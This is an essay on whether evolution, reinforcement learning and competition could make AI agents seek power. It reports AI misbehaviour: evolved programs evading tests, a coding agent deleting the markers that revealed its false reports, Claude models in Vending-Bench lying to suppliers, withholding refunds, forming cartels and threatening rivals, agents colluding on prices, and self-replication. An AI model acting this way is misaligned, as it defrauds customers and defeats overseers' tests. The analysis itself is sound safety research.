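Boudry and Friederich think the worry returns if people lose control of copying. An AI system that copied itself without supervision would resemble a domestic animal gone feral. If the copies varied, blind selection could begin. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition for processing time and money could then produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Someone might set up such a competition deliberately, or release a self-copying system by mistake.

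They doubt that even escaped systems would evolve blindly for long, because superintelligent systems would presumably design their own successors. This planning would reduce blind selection within a lineage (agents descended from the same original), but selection between lineages would continue. Similarly, even if a hundred firms each plan their next product carefully, customers will still drive most of them out of business.

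### What buyers and developers select for

When AI systems are domesticated, which traits are selected depends on what people reward. Boudry and Friederich expect developers, customers and regulators to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, and they cite aviation as a precedent. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers want safe flights, so competition has helped make flying safer. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which revealed serious security failures.

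A plane crash harms the airline's own passengers, but someone who hires an agent to check contracts may never learn that it slowed down a stranger's job on the same cluster. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to reject agents that harm their own users, but less reason to reject agents that take compute from other people.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, raise a related objection in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction, but Müller and his co-authors find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. A company may select for docility, while the platforms that use its model select for engagement or for evading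 filters, and adversaries select for offensive capability. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder controls it.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the crops and breeds of medieval Europe. He adds that such diversity should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. This argument is persuasive for traits that only some buyers want. But nearly all buyers want their work finished, and if reserving extra compute helps with most kinds of work, buyers with otherwise different preferences could all favour agents that reserve it.

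At OpenAI in 2025, buyers and the developer selected in opposite directions. In April, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in small trials had liked the update, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after public complaints. In August, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but restored the older model for paying customers after users objected.

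Buyers and developers were therefore selecting for both profit and good conduct, and the balance between the two depended on what they could see. Flattery was obvious enough that people complained about it. An agent that reserves 6 units of compute when it needs 4 would attract much less attention, unless somebody had to pay for the extra 2.

### Retraining against selection

Boudry argues that laboratories train bad behaviour out of the next release, so a deceptive model gains nothing in evolutionary terms. In the Price equation, retraining counts as change in transmission, which can outweigh selection.

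In the earlier example with ten agents, selection added 0.2 units to the average reservation in one round. Suppose it keeps adding 0.2 per round, and the developer then retrains every agent, removing a fraction f of whatever it reserves above the 4 units it needs. The average excess settles where the two effects balance, at

0.2 × (1 − f)/f.

The agents end up reserving 1.8 units too many if retraining removes 10% of the excess each round, but only 0.2 too many if it removes half. The developer doesn't have to change how the operator picks agents, but it must keep retraining them, because selection would start to raise the average again as soon as retraining stopped.

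This calculation assumes that retraining applies to all of the excess. If half of each round's increase instead takes a form the developer's tests miss, such as memory held under another job's name, that hidden part grows by 0.1 units a round with nothing to offset it. After 50 rounds it amounts to 5 units, though the tests would have shown a fleet under good control throughout.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and that such tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed well enough for thousands of years by looking at the animals, without knowing any genetics. But breeders also had some bad surprises. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became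 active again.

The two sides also disagree about what happens as AI systems become more intelligent. Müller and his co-authors note that breeders chose animals and crops for traits such as milk or fur colour, which had little effect on whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry points to chess computers, which far surpass any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. That is good evidence that skill alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. But unlike a chess program, which can only choose moves, an agent with a command line can change its own quota, so greater skill gives it more ways to get round its limits, whatever its motive.

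Boudry and Friederich consider an agent that works out how people select among agents and hides its selfishness to pass. They reply that this presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For a Darwinian explanation to work, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever selecting effectively against it. But one digital experiment showed that a population can evolve to pass tests without any member having a motive to deceive.

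### Evolution in a computer

Since the early 1990s, researchers have let programs evolve without choosing which ones reproduce. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, programs shared a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions. Ray began with a single program, 80 instructions long, that copied itself into free memory. The system gave each program a slice of processor time in turn and deleted programs when memory filled up, usually starting with the oldest. It also flipped bits at random and made occasional copying errors.

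The programs soon filled the memory, and parasites appeared, although nobody had rewarded parasitism or the behaviours that evolved in response. One parasite was 45 instructions long because it had lost the code for copying and ran its neighbour's copying code instead. It could reproduce quickly, but only while it had hosts nearby. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others became "hyper-parasites", which captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

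Programs multiplied in Tierra without necessarily growing larger, because the scheduling rule determined whether holding more memory was an advantage. When every program received the same slice of time, shorter ones finished copying sooner, and a self-copying program of just 22 instructions evolved. Ray could also make the slice depend on a program's length. Selection then favoured large programs if time rose faster than length, and small ones if it rose more slowly.

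Avida, a later system, gives each program its own memory and processor and can reward useful work. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation, which tests whether two inputs match bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of 50 when the experimenters did not reward the simpler operations that could serve as steps towards it. In this competition for compute, the ability to do the rewarded tasks spread.

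The experiment on passing tests also took place in Avida. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The programs had evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and to stop copying while they were in it. Ofria made the inputs match those outside, and programs then evolved to perform speed-raising tasks only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing. The programs were not aware of being tested. The test deleted only the fast copiers it detected, so it selected for programs that evaded detection.

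Müller and his co-authors expect something similar if AI systems spread beyond human control, and compare it to antibiotics selecting for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

Programs can also become self-copying by chance. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a computer with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Their system repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it again. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over in about 40% of runs. This happened even without random mutation, because the strings kept altering one another. The researchers had not written a self-copying program or set a goal, but their language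 included instructions for copying a byte from one place to another. No self-copying programs emerged in a much simpler language they also tried.

In recent work, language models produce the variation. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, asks a model to rewrite one of them, and tests the result on programming problems. The agents' success rate on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. As Boudry points out, this is still breeding, because researchers chose the tests. Even so, when the researchers asked for agents that didn't falsely report using their tools, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed false reports.

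Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a memory and try to make one another crash. Each new program had to beat all its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs became better at defeating human-written opponents they had never met, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. The programs were aggressive, but Core War can be won only through aggression.

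| System | Source of copying | What was scarce | Source of variation | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A hand-written program | Memory and processor time | Random errors | Surviving and copying |
| Avida (2003) | A hand-written program | Room for programs | Random errors | Copying, with extra time for logic tasks |
| *Computational Life* | Instructions for copying bytes | Room for strings | Strings rewriting one another, plus mutation | Surviving and copying |
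| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers' system | Turns to be rewritten | A language model | Scores on coding tests |
| *Digital Red Queen* | The researchers' system | Memory shared in the game | A language model | Beating earlier programs |

Expansion in these systems depended on a way to copy, a source of variation, and rules that let successful programs keep spreading. Scarcity determined which programs displaced which others. Schmidgall (2021) observes in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* that without self-reproduction, a designer has to build selection in by hand. His neural programs had to copy the code that trained them, and those that matured faster left more copies. Selection may not always require copying, since *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes a model in which units that modify their surroundings undergo selection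 without reproducing.

These experiments do not suggest that selection for acquisition would continue forever. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) surveys systems in which self-copying patterns evolve in a shared space, and reports that nearly all of them ended up with one or a few dominant species. It also reports that nobody yet has a general method for preventing this.

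AI agents already meet some of the conditions. Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which language models copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into a machine to do so. A feral population would also need copies that differ in inherited ways and keep spreading for many generations. Boudry thinks it would take millions of generations to produce a unified agent with an instinct for self-preservation. A million generations would take just under two years for a program that copied itself every minute, and 114 years for one that did so every hour. Simple exploitation could appear much sooner, as Tierra's parasites did. In their letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a deployment's capacity to evolve was great enough to need controls.

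### When selection favours cooperation

Even blind selection doesn't always favour selfish individuals. In Tierra, hyper-parasites drove out the parasites. Programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups then replaced the hyper-parasites, although cheats evolved that exploited these groups.

Kin selection is one reason. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when

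r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and both count offspring or copies. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same inherited trait. It is about 1/2 for full siblings, so helping a sibling has to bring more than twice what it costs. Identical copies of an agent have a relatedness of 1 in a mixed population, so any help that brings more than it costs can spread.

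Suppose a company runs ten copies each of agents A and B. One A agent gives up compute it would have used to close one case, and another A agent uses it to close three. The company may rank the helper lower and drop it, but the copy that benefited has the same weights. If the company copies whichever agents close the most cases, copies of A will replace copies of B. The company could prevent this by always keeping ten copies of each, because A agents would then compete only with one another.

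A lineage shaped in this way would have little internal conflict, and kin selection would give it no reason to spare other lineages or humans. Its members might also care little for their own survival, like worker bees that die defending the hive. An agent could accept being shut down if its compute went to another copy, while the lineage kept expanding. A test that looked only for self-preservation in single agents would therefore be falsely reassuring. But sharing the same weights isn't enough to make today's copies behave this way. Selection would first have to favour lineages whose members help one another, and operators now mostly start and stop copies for other reasons.

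Reciprocity can extend cooperation across lineages because it depends on a partner's behaviour, not its ancestry. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, suppose some agents cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move, while the rest always defect. If pairs meet at random and play n rounds on average, the reciprocators do better than the defectors once their share of the population exceeds 1/(2n − 3). That threshold is about 6% for ten rounds and a third for three rounds. With two or fewer rounds, the reciprocators can't do better. Selection can therefore favour cooperation between lineages that meet often, but only among agents that can return a favour or punish a betrayal.

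Group selection can restrain agents that would otherwise overload a shared server. In the earlier example, a burst of queries raised the sender's payoff by 2 and lowered the average payoff of its team of ten by 0.7. Suppose an operator assigns agents to teams at random and scores each one on a mix of its own payoff and its team's average. Restraint will spread only if the team's average makes up more than 74% of the score.

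Selection between teams reduces conflict inside them and increases the reward for beating other teams. A team may become something like a new individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. A team of agents would become such a unit only if operators copied whole teams, including how their members divide the work. If operators select only individual agents, a team that works well together cannot pass on its division of work.

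### Patient agents with different values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, have each argued that many people overstate the risk that long competition would eliminate every value except the drive to spread. An agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever it plans to do with them later.

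Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, imagines one party that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. Before making people happy, the first party would gather resources too, or join with others to stop the second from expanding unchecked. Christiano thinks natural selection favours patience above all, much as patient investors end up with more wealth than those who spend their returns. Animals evolved an urge to multiply because they can't plan from distant goals, and human parents can't choose their children's values. Machines might be able to do both, in which case selection would no longer have to work through selfish urges.

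Shulman estimated how much such patience would slow a civilisation in Hanson's colonisation race. A civilisation that eventually wants worlds full of happy lives has to carry extra instructions on its probes, which he suggested might slow them by one part in a trillion. When a civilisation that cared only about expanding had travelled 10 billion light years, the patient one would be about a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe limits how far either can go, so the faster civilisation would never have time to turn that lead into a monopoly. Error-correcting codes could also protect the instructions from mutation. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

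How much a value reduces an agent's share of resources depends on when the agent acts on it. Suppose two lineages each hold half of all compute and could grow by 10% a month. If one uses some of its compute for its own goals and so grows by only 9% a month, it will hold about a quarter of the total after ten years. Its share would fall by the same amount whether it used that compute to cure diseases or to make paperclips. If it instead reinvested all its compute for ten years and only then started curing diseases, it would still hold half when it started.

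Competition among patient agents would therefore select only weakly among their final values. This gives less reason to fear that selection must replace good values with bad ones. The prediction that agents will expand still stands, and is in one respect stronger, because agents with kind values would expand too.

The argument relies on agents that can plan far ahead and pass their values on intact. *Should we expect the future to be good* notes that Christiano seems to assume each generation will create the next according to its own values. AI agents do not yet do this, since developers train the next model. Most agents also can't postpone their purpose, because a customer who wants a contract checked today won't wait ten years. If an operator allots compute according to the work agents complete, an agent gets more by checking the contract, and one that saved its compute for later would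 lose its share.

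## Training and trading against rivals

Selection can change a fleet of agents without changing any individual agent, while reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. A developer who rewards an agent for beating rivals may teach it to take resources those rivals need, even if the developer never rewards this directly and the agent never reasons about power.

### How reward builds a habit

A simple rule for how reinforcement learning changes an agent's choice among several strategies is

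Δp_i = η × p_i × (R_i − R̄).

Here p_i is the probability that the agent uses strategy i, R_i is the average reward that strategy earns, R̄ is the agent's average reward over all its strategies, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose an agent that checks contracts reserves extra compute on 10% of its jobs. It wins the customer's next order 60% of the time when it reserves extra and 50% of the time when it doesn't, for an average of 51%. With η set to 1, the probability of reserving extra rises from 10% to 10.9% in one update. The calculation doesn't include why the extra compute helped or who went without it.

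Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe how variants spread through a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for the strategies inside a language model during reinforcement learning, and finds that training can make even a correct strategy less common if it is less general than the alternatives. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, likewise treats a model as a collection of computations that gain or lose influence over its actions.

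Reinforcement learning selects among strategies within one agent. When the operator in the earlier example copied the best of ten agents, the ones that reserved 4 units stayed as they were, and the operator could still have gone back to them. Reinforcement learning changes the 4-unit agent itself into one that reserves 6 units. Every copy released afterwards also reserves 6, so the operator has no restrained copies to fall back on unless the developer kept an older version.

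The two processes often happen together. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of one model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the rest, much as a customer gives the next job to whichever instance finished the last one. Both depend on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. An automated scorer that checks only whether an agent completed its task will reward every completion, including those achieved by taking another agent's compute.

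### Apples and beams

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) showed that this kind of learning could produce aggression towards a competitor. They put two agents on a grid where each apple collected was worth 1 point and reappeared after a fixed delay. Each agent could also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice left the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earned no points.

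The agents used Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the estimate moves towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the next action, and γ is the discount rate. The second term passes credit backwards in time. If apples are easier to get while the rival is away, situations without a rival come to have high values, and so does the shot that brings them about.

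Suppose that one apple appears every five steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each collects 0.1 apples a step. An agent that spends four steps aiming at its rival gives up 0.4 apples. If it then has the grid to itself for 25 steps, it collects 0.2 apples a step, which is 2.5 more in total than it would have collected by sharing. Now suppose that apples are so plentiful that each agent collects one every two steps, the most its movement speed allows. An agent that removes its rival then gives up 2 apples while aiming and gains none in return.

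Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired its beam, divided by the time both agents spent in the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were slower to reappear or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Where further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

They also played policies from the harshest and the most generous conditions against each other. Most of the games that posed a social dilemma had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful rival, and a peaceful agent facing an attacker did worse than it would have by fighting back, because two attackers at least took turns being alone with the apples.

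Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more readily, because an agent gives up some reward while aiming and benefits only later. The exception was a grid with more apples than one agent could ever have collected. Larger neural networks also made the agents more aggressive, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple. But in a second game, in which two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative. In both games, larger networks helped the agents learn the harder skill, which was attacking in the first and hunting together in the second.

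These agents did not model each other's learning, and the researchers said their model covers only behaviour that arises by habit. Strategic insecurity requires forecasting what a rival will do, and these agents attacked without doing so. The result is therefore good evidence that training is a separate mechanism.

### Twelve agents and an orchard

In a follow-up, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed twelve agents on a larger map with a shared supply of apples, which grew back faster if other apples were nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four others were close, a 1% chance if one or two were, and no chance if none were. If the agents stripped a patch bare, nothing grew there until the game restarted. One hit from a beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

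The researchers tracked four measures of how the group was doing: the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the game they were still collecting apples (a sign of sustainable use), and how much of the time agents were free of the beam's penalty. The group went through three phases:

- For about 900 games, the agents wandered, learned where the apples were and stopped using their beams. Harvests were high.
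- They then became so good at collecting that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had been moving at random.
- From about game 1,500, they learned to shoot one another, at first only when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful too. Harvests recovered and ended slightly above their original level, because there were fewer agents collecting at any one time.

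An agent trained alone on a smaller map learned to harvest almost optimally and left enough apples to regrow, so the learning method alone did not cause the overuse. When rivals were present, another agent was likely to take an apple left on the tree.

The agents also learned to hold territory. When only one of the twelve had a working beam, it drove the others out of one area and harvested there without exhausting it. It collected more apples than the rest while moving over a smaller part of the map, so it acquired resources only up to a point. The other eleven, which couldn't exclude anyone, exhausted the land they shared. An agent that can keep others out has a reason to look after what it holds.

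The agents also fought more than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent did better by shooting than by not shooting, however many of the others shot, so the equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. The average harvest would have been highest if seven of the agents had not shot. On maps that had walled regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards. If one region was also richer than the others, that agent's early lead lasted.

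Perolat and colleagues note that their agents could not bargain, build consensus or appeal to an authority. Language-model agents can do all three and can also lie.

### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a benchmark called Vending-Bench in which a language model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers complaints. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current single-player version, in which some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the model's final balance, averaged over five runs.

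Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals by having several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Customers are a rivalrous resource because someone who has just bought a drink from one machine won't buy another from the next. The models can email each other, trade stock and send payments. Andon Labs ranks the models by their individual balances, so a model can move up by earning more or by causing a rival to earn less.

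The best-known misconduct came from Anthropic's Claude models. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on tests in which it told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the model's balance. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to join a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and kept its own good ones secret. When one competitor ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a markup of over 70%. In the single-player version, Opus 4.6 falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and it promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

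Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes how an early version made a competitor its wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off supplies to control the competitor's prices. Claude Fable 5 also tried to make a rival dependent on it. Making a rival dependent is the closest that agents in the Arena came to seeking power in the sense used here, because control over a rival's supplies is useful for many later purposes, such as setting its prices or driving it out of business. It was also a way to score well at the assigned task.

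Some of this misconduct, including the lies in the single-player game, happened without rivals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena. But the presence of competitors also gives models new ways to misbehave, such as forming a cartel, so more misconduct there doesn't show that competition made the models more willing to cheat.

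Winning didn't require dishonesty either. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* relays a comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 still lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and stood to benefit from the contrast, made the comparison public, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. If honest agents can win, rewarding the winner doesn't necessarily teach deception.

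Anthropic attributed its models' aggressive business conduct to two kinds of training, one specific to running businesses and the other meant to help models resist adversaries. The conduct disappeared in Opus 4.8, which the company trained without either kind. The Arena's incentives had not changed, so an agent that lied only because lying was profitable there should have kept lying. This suggests that the conduct was a trained habit rather than the result of instrumental reasoning that any capable model would do on its own.

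The comparison cannot isolate the effect of either kind of training, because Anthropic removed both together and successive models also differ in many other ways. It also doesn't show that scarcity produced the habit. A model trained to resist swindlers might come to treat every supplier as a swindler, even if it never had to compete for anything.

Price coordination has appeared again since then. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Price coordination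 may be harder to train away than lying to suppliers, because every seller gains from it and it requires no hostility towards anyone in the conversation.

### From rivalry to collusion

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler pricing experiment. Three to eight agents sold the same good, which each bought wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If buyers go to the cheapest seller, each seller has a reason to undercut the others slightly, and in a single round the price should fall to about 10.

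When the agents had a private channel for messages, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which customers each would serve. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Repetition makes such an agreement possible, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If n sellers share the profit equally, a seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round and then permanently loses its share. The agreement can hold if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Collusion should be harder to sustain in larger groups, because each member's share is smaller, which makes cheating more tempting.

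Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which the company also counts as collusion. Matching is weaker evidence than an agreed floor, because identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge identical prices. How far the shared price stayed above 10 would distinguish collusion from competition, but the company's account does not include that figure. If the price stayed high, a ban on private messages would not have been enough to protect buyers.

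In the same company's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to defect at the same time, and their total rewards collapsed. With the payoffs used earlier, each agent's reward would drop from 3 points a round to 1.

Anthropic attributes both results to agents behaving alike. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. Similarity helps sellers when they all see the advantage of a high price, but it hurts players if they all see an advantage in defecting. Agents from different companies may behave less alike, which could make cartels less stable, as GPT-5.6 Sol's undercutting suggests.

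A cartel fits poorly with the argument that competition produces power-seeking. Its members make more money than they would by competing, but they do it by avoiding competition with each other, at their customers' expense. An observer looking for agents that seize resources from one another would see no conflict. A cartel also has no built-in tendency to expand, since its members profit by selling less at a higher price.

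### Winning an audience

The Arena and the pricing game test agents after training. El and Zou (2025) used competition to train models in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

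The trained models beat their untrained versions by modest margins. The largest gain was for Qwen on social media, where the model trained with text feedback won 57.5% of its contests. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, real people also preferred the trained model's version, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons.

To look for side effects, the researchers had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harmful content. These are the percentages of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

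| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. Nobody had rewarded the models specifically for inventing facts, but the audience couldn't check the facts and sometimes preferred the invented version.

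Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The headline 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on the social media task, where Llama's rate fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 percentage points raised its misrepresentation by 5.7%. The same method raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, but barely improved its sales.

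In training, the model's drafts competed with other drafts by the same model. El and Zou did not train a comparison model with an audience that rated each message separately, so it is unclear whether competition mattered or whether any training to please this audience would have had the same effect. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, trained partly on users' ratings, suggests that training for approval can have such an effect without competition.

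### Inside the game and outside it

Most of the conduct described so far resembles bluffing in poker, which no one takes as a sign that the player will steal from the other players after the game. The agents took apples, customers and simulated dollars because those were the score or led directly to it.

The DeepMind agents had only eight actions, all ways to move, turn, shoot or stand still on a grid, so they could not have sought more computing power even if training had inclined them to. A vending agent could do more, but its suppliers and money existed only in the simulation. To seek resources outside the game, it would have had to do something like alter its recorded balance, get more processing time, or keep a means of influence after the simulated year ended. None of the lies, cartels or threats reported from the Arena involved anything like this.

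*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Arena also knew they were in a simulation. They may have treated it as a game like Monopoly, where players try to bankrupt their friends. A co-founder of Andon Labs was less reassured, because it is unclear whether models reliably tell a simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do. Lying to a customer about a refund also differs from outplaying a rival, because the customer isn't competing, and a deployed agent with the same habit would be defrauding someone.

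Researchers could test whether the habit extends beyond the game by offering an Arena agent spare compute that has no effect on its sales, or by leaving it running with no rivals after the final ranking. An agent that acquires resources only to win should ignore the compute and stop obstructing others. One with a general habit of acquisition might continue, like the agent that kept collecting keys after it had opened every box. When Anthropic gave several agents conflicting tasks on a shared machine, the agents attacked one another's accounts and processes, but there too the attacks served their tasks.

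### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Developers train their models in many environments, including coding problems, web tasks and simulated businesses, and this variety affects which habits last. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it against several real training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

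Training across many environments can favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one. Suppose a trick suited to one environment starts out 10,000 times as common as a strategy that works everywhere, and each training episode in which a strategy helps makes it 1% more common relative to doing nothing special. After 1,000 episodes in a single environment, both have grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the developer instead spreads the 1,000 episodes evenly over 100 environments, each environment's trick helps in only 10 episodes and grows by about 10%. The general strategy helps in all 1,000 and ends up nearly twice as common as any one trick.

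*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a heavily simplified mathematical model. In this model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start. The paper presents this effect of variety as a hypothesis.

Acquiring resources could be a general strategy too. Keeping spare compute might help with coding, research and trading, whereas a trick for overcharging a competitor who has run out of chocolate helps only in a vending game. Varied training would reinforce keeping spare compute in every environment where the compute was free to the agent and the scoring ignored the harm to others. If most environments instead charged for compute or penalised agents for exceeding their quotas, the general strategy would be to check the limits and stay within them. Varied training strengthens whatever behaviour the environments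 reward in common, so developers' choices about prices and penalties matter as much as the number of environments.

Evidence about trained models is mixed even for reward-seeking, which researchers have studied more directly. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Neither experiment tested whether a model had learned to gather compute or money that its task didn't require.

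## How agents behave when resources are scarce

Competition might change an agent's behaviour without further training. For example, an agent that normally shares could start taking from others once there isn't enough for everyone. To test this, researchers have put language-model agents into small simulated worlds where food, energy or server capacity runs short. The models' weights stay fixed, so the agents' behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and what happens to them in the simulation.

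### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Their agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source. An agent could use 150 units to produce an offspring. It could also give energy to its neighbours, or kill them and take theirs. The researchers gave the agents no goal but told them they would die if their energy fell below zero.

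When food was plentiful and agents could neither attack nor share, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps. This was expansion-oriented behaviour, since nobody had asked the agents to reproduce, but they also had no task and few other actions to choose from. In a later experiment that capped the population at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce.

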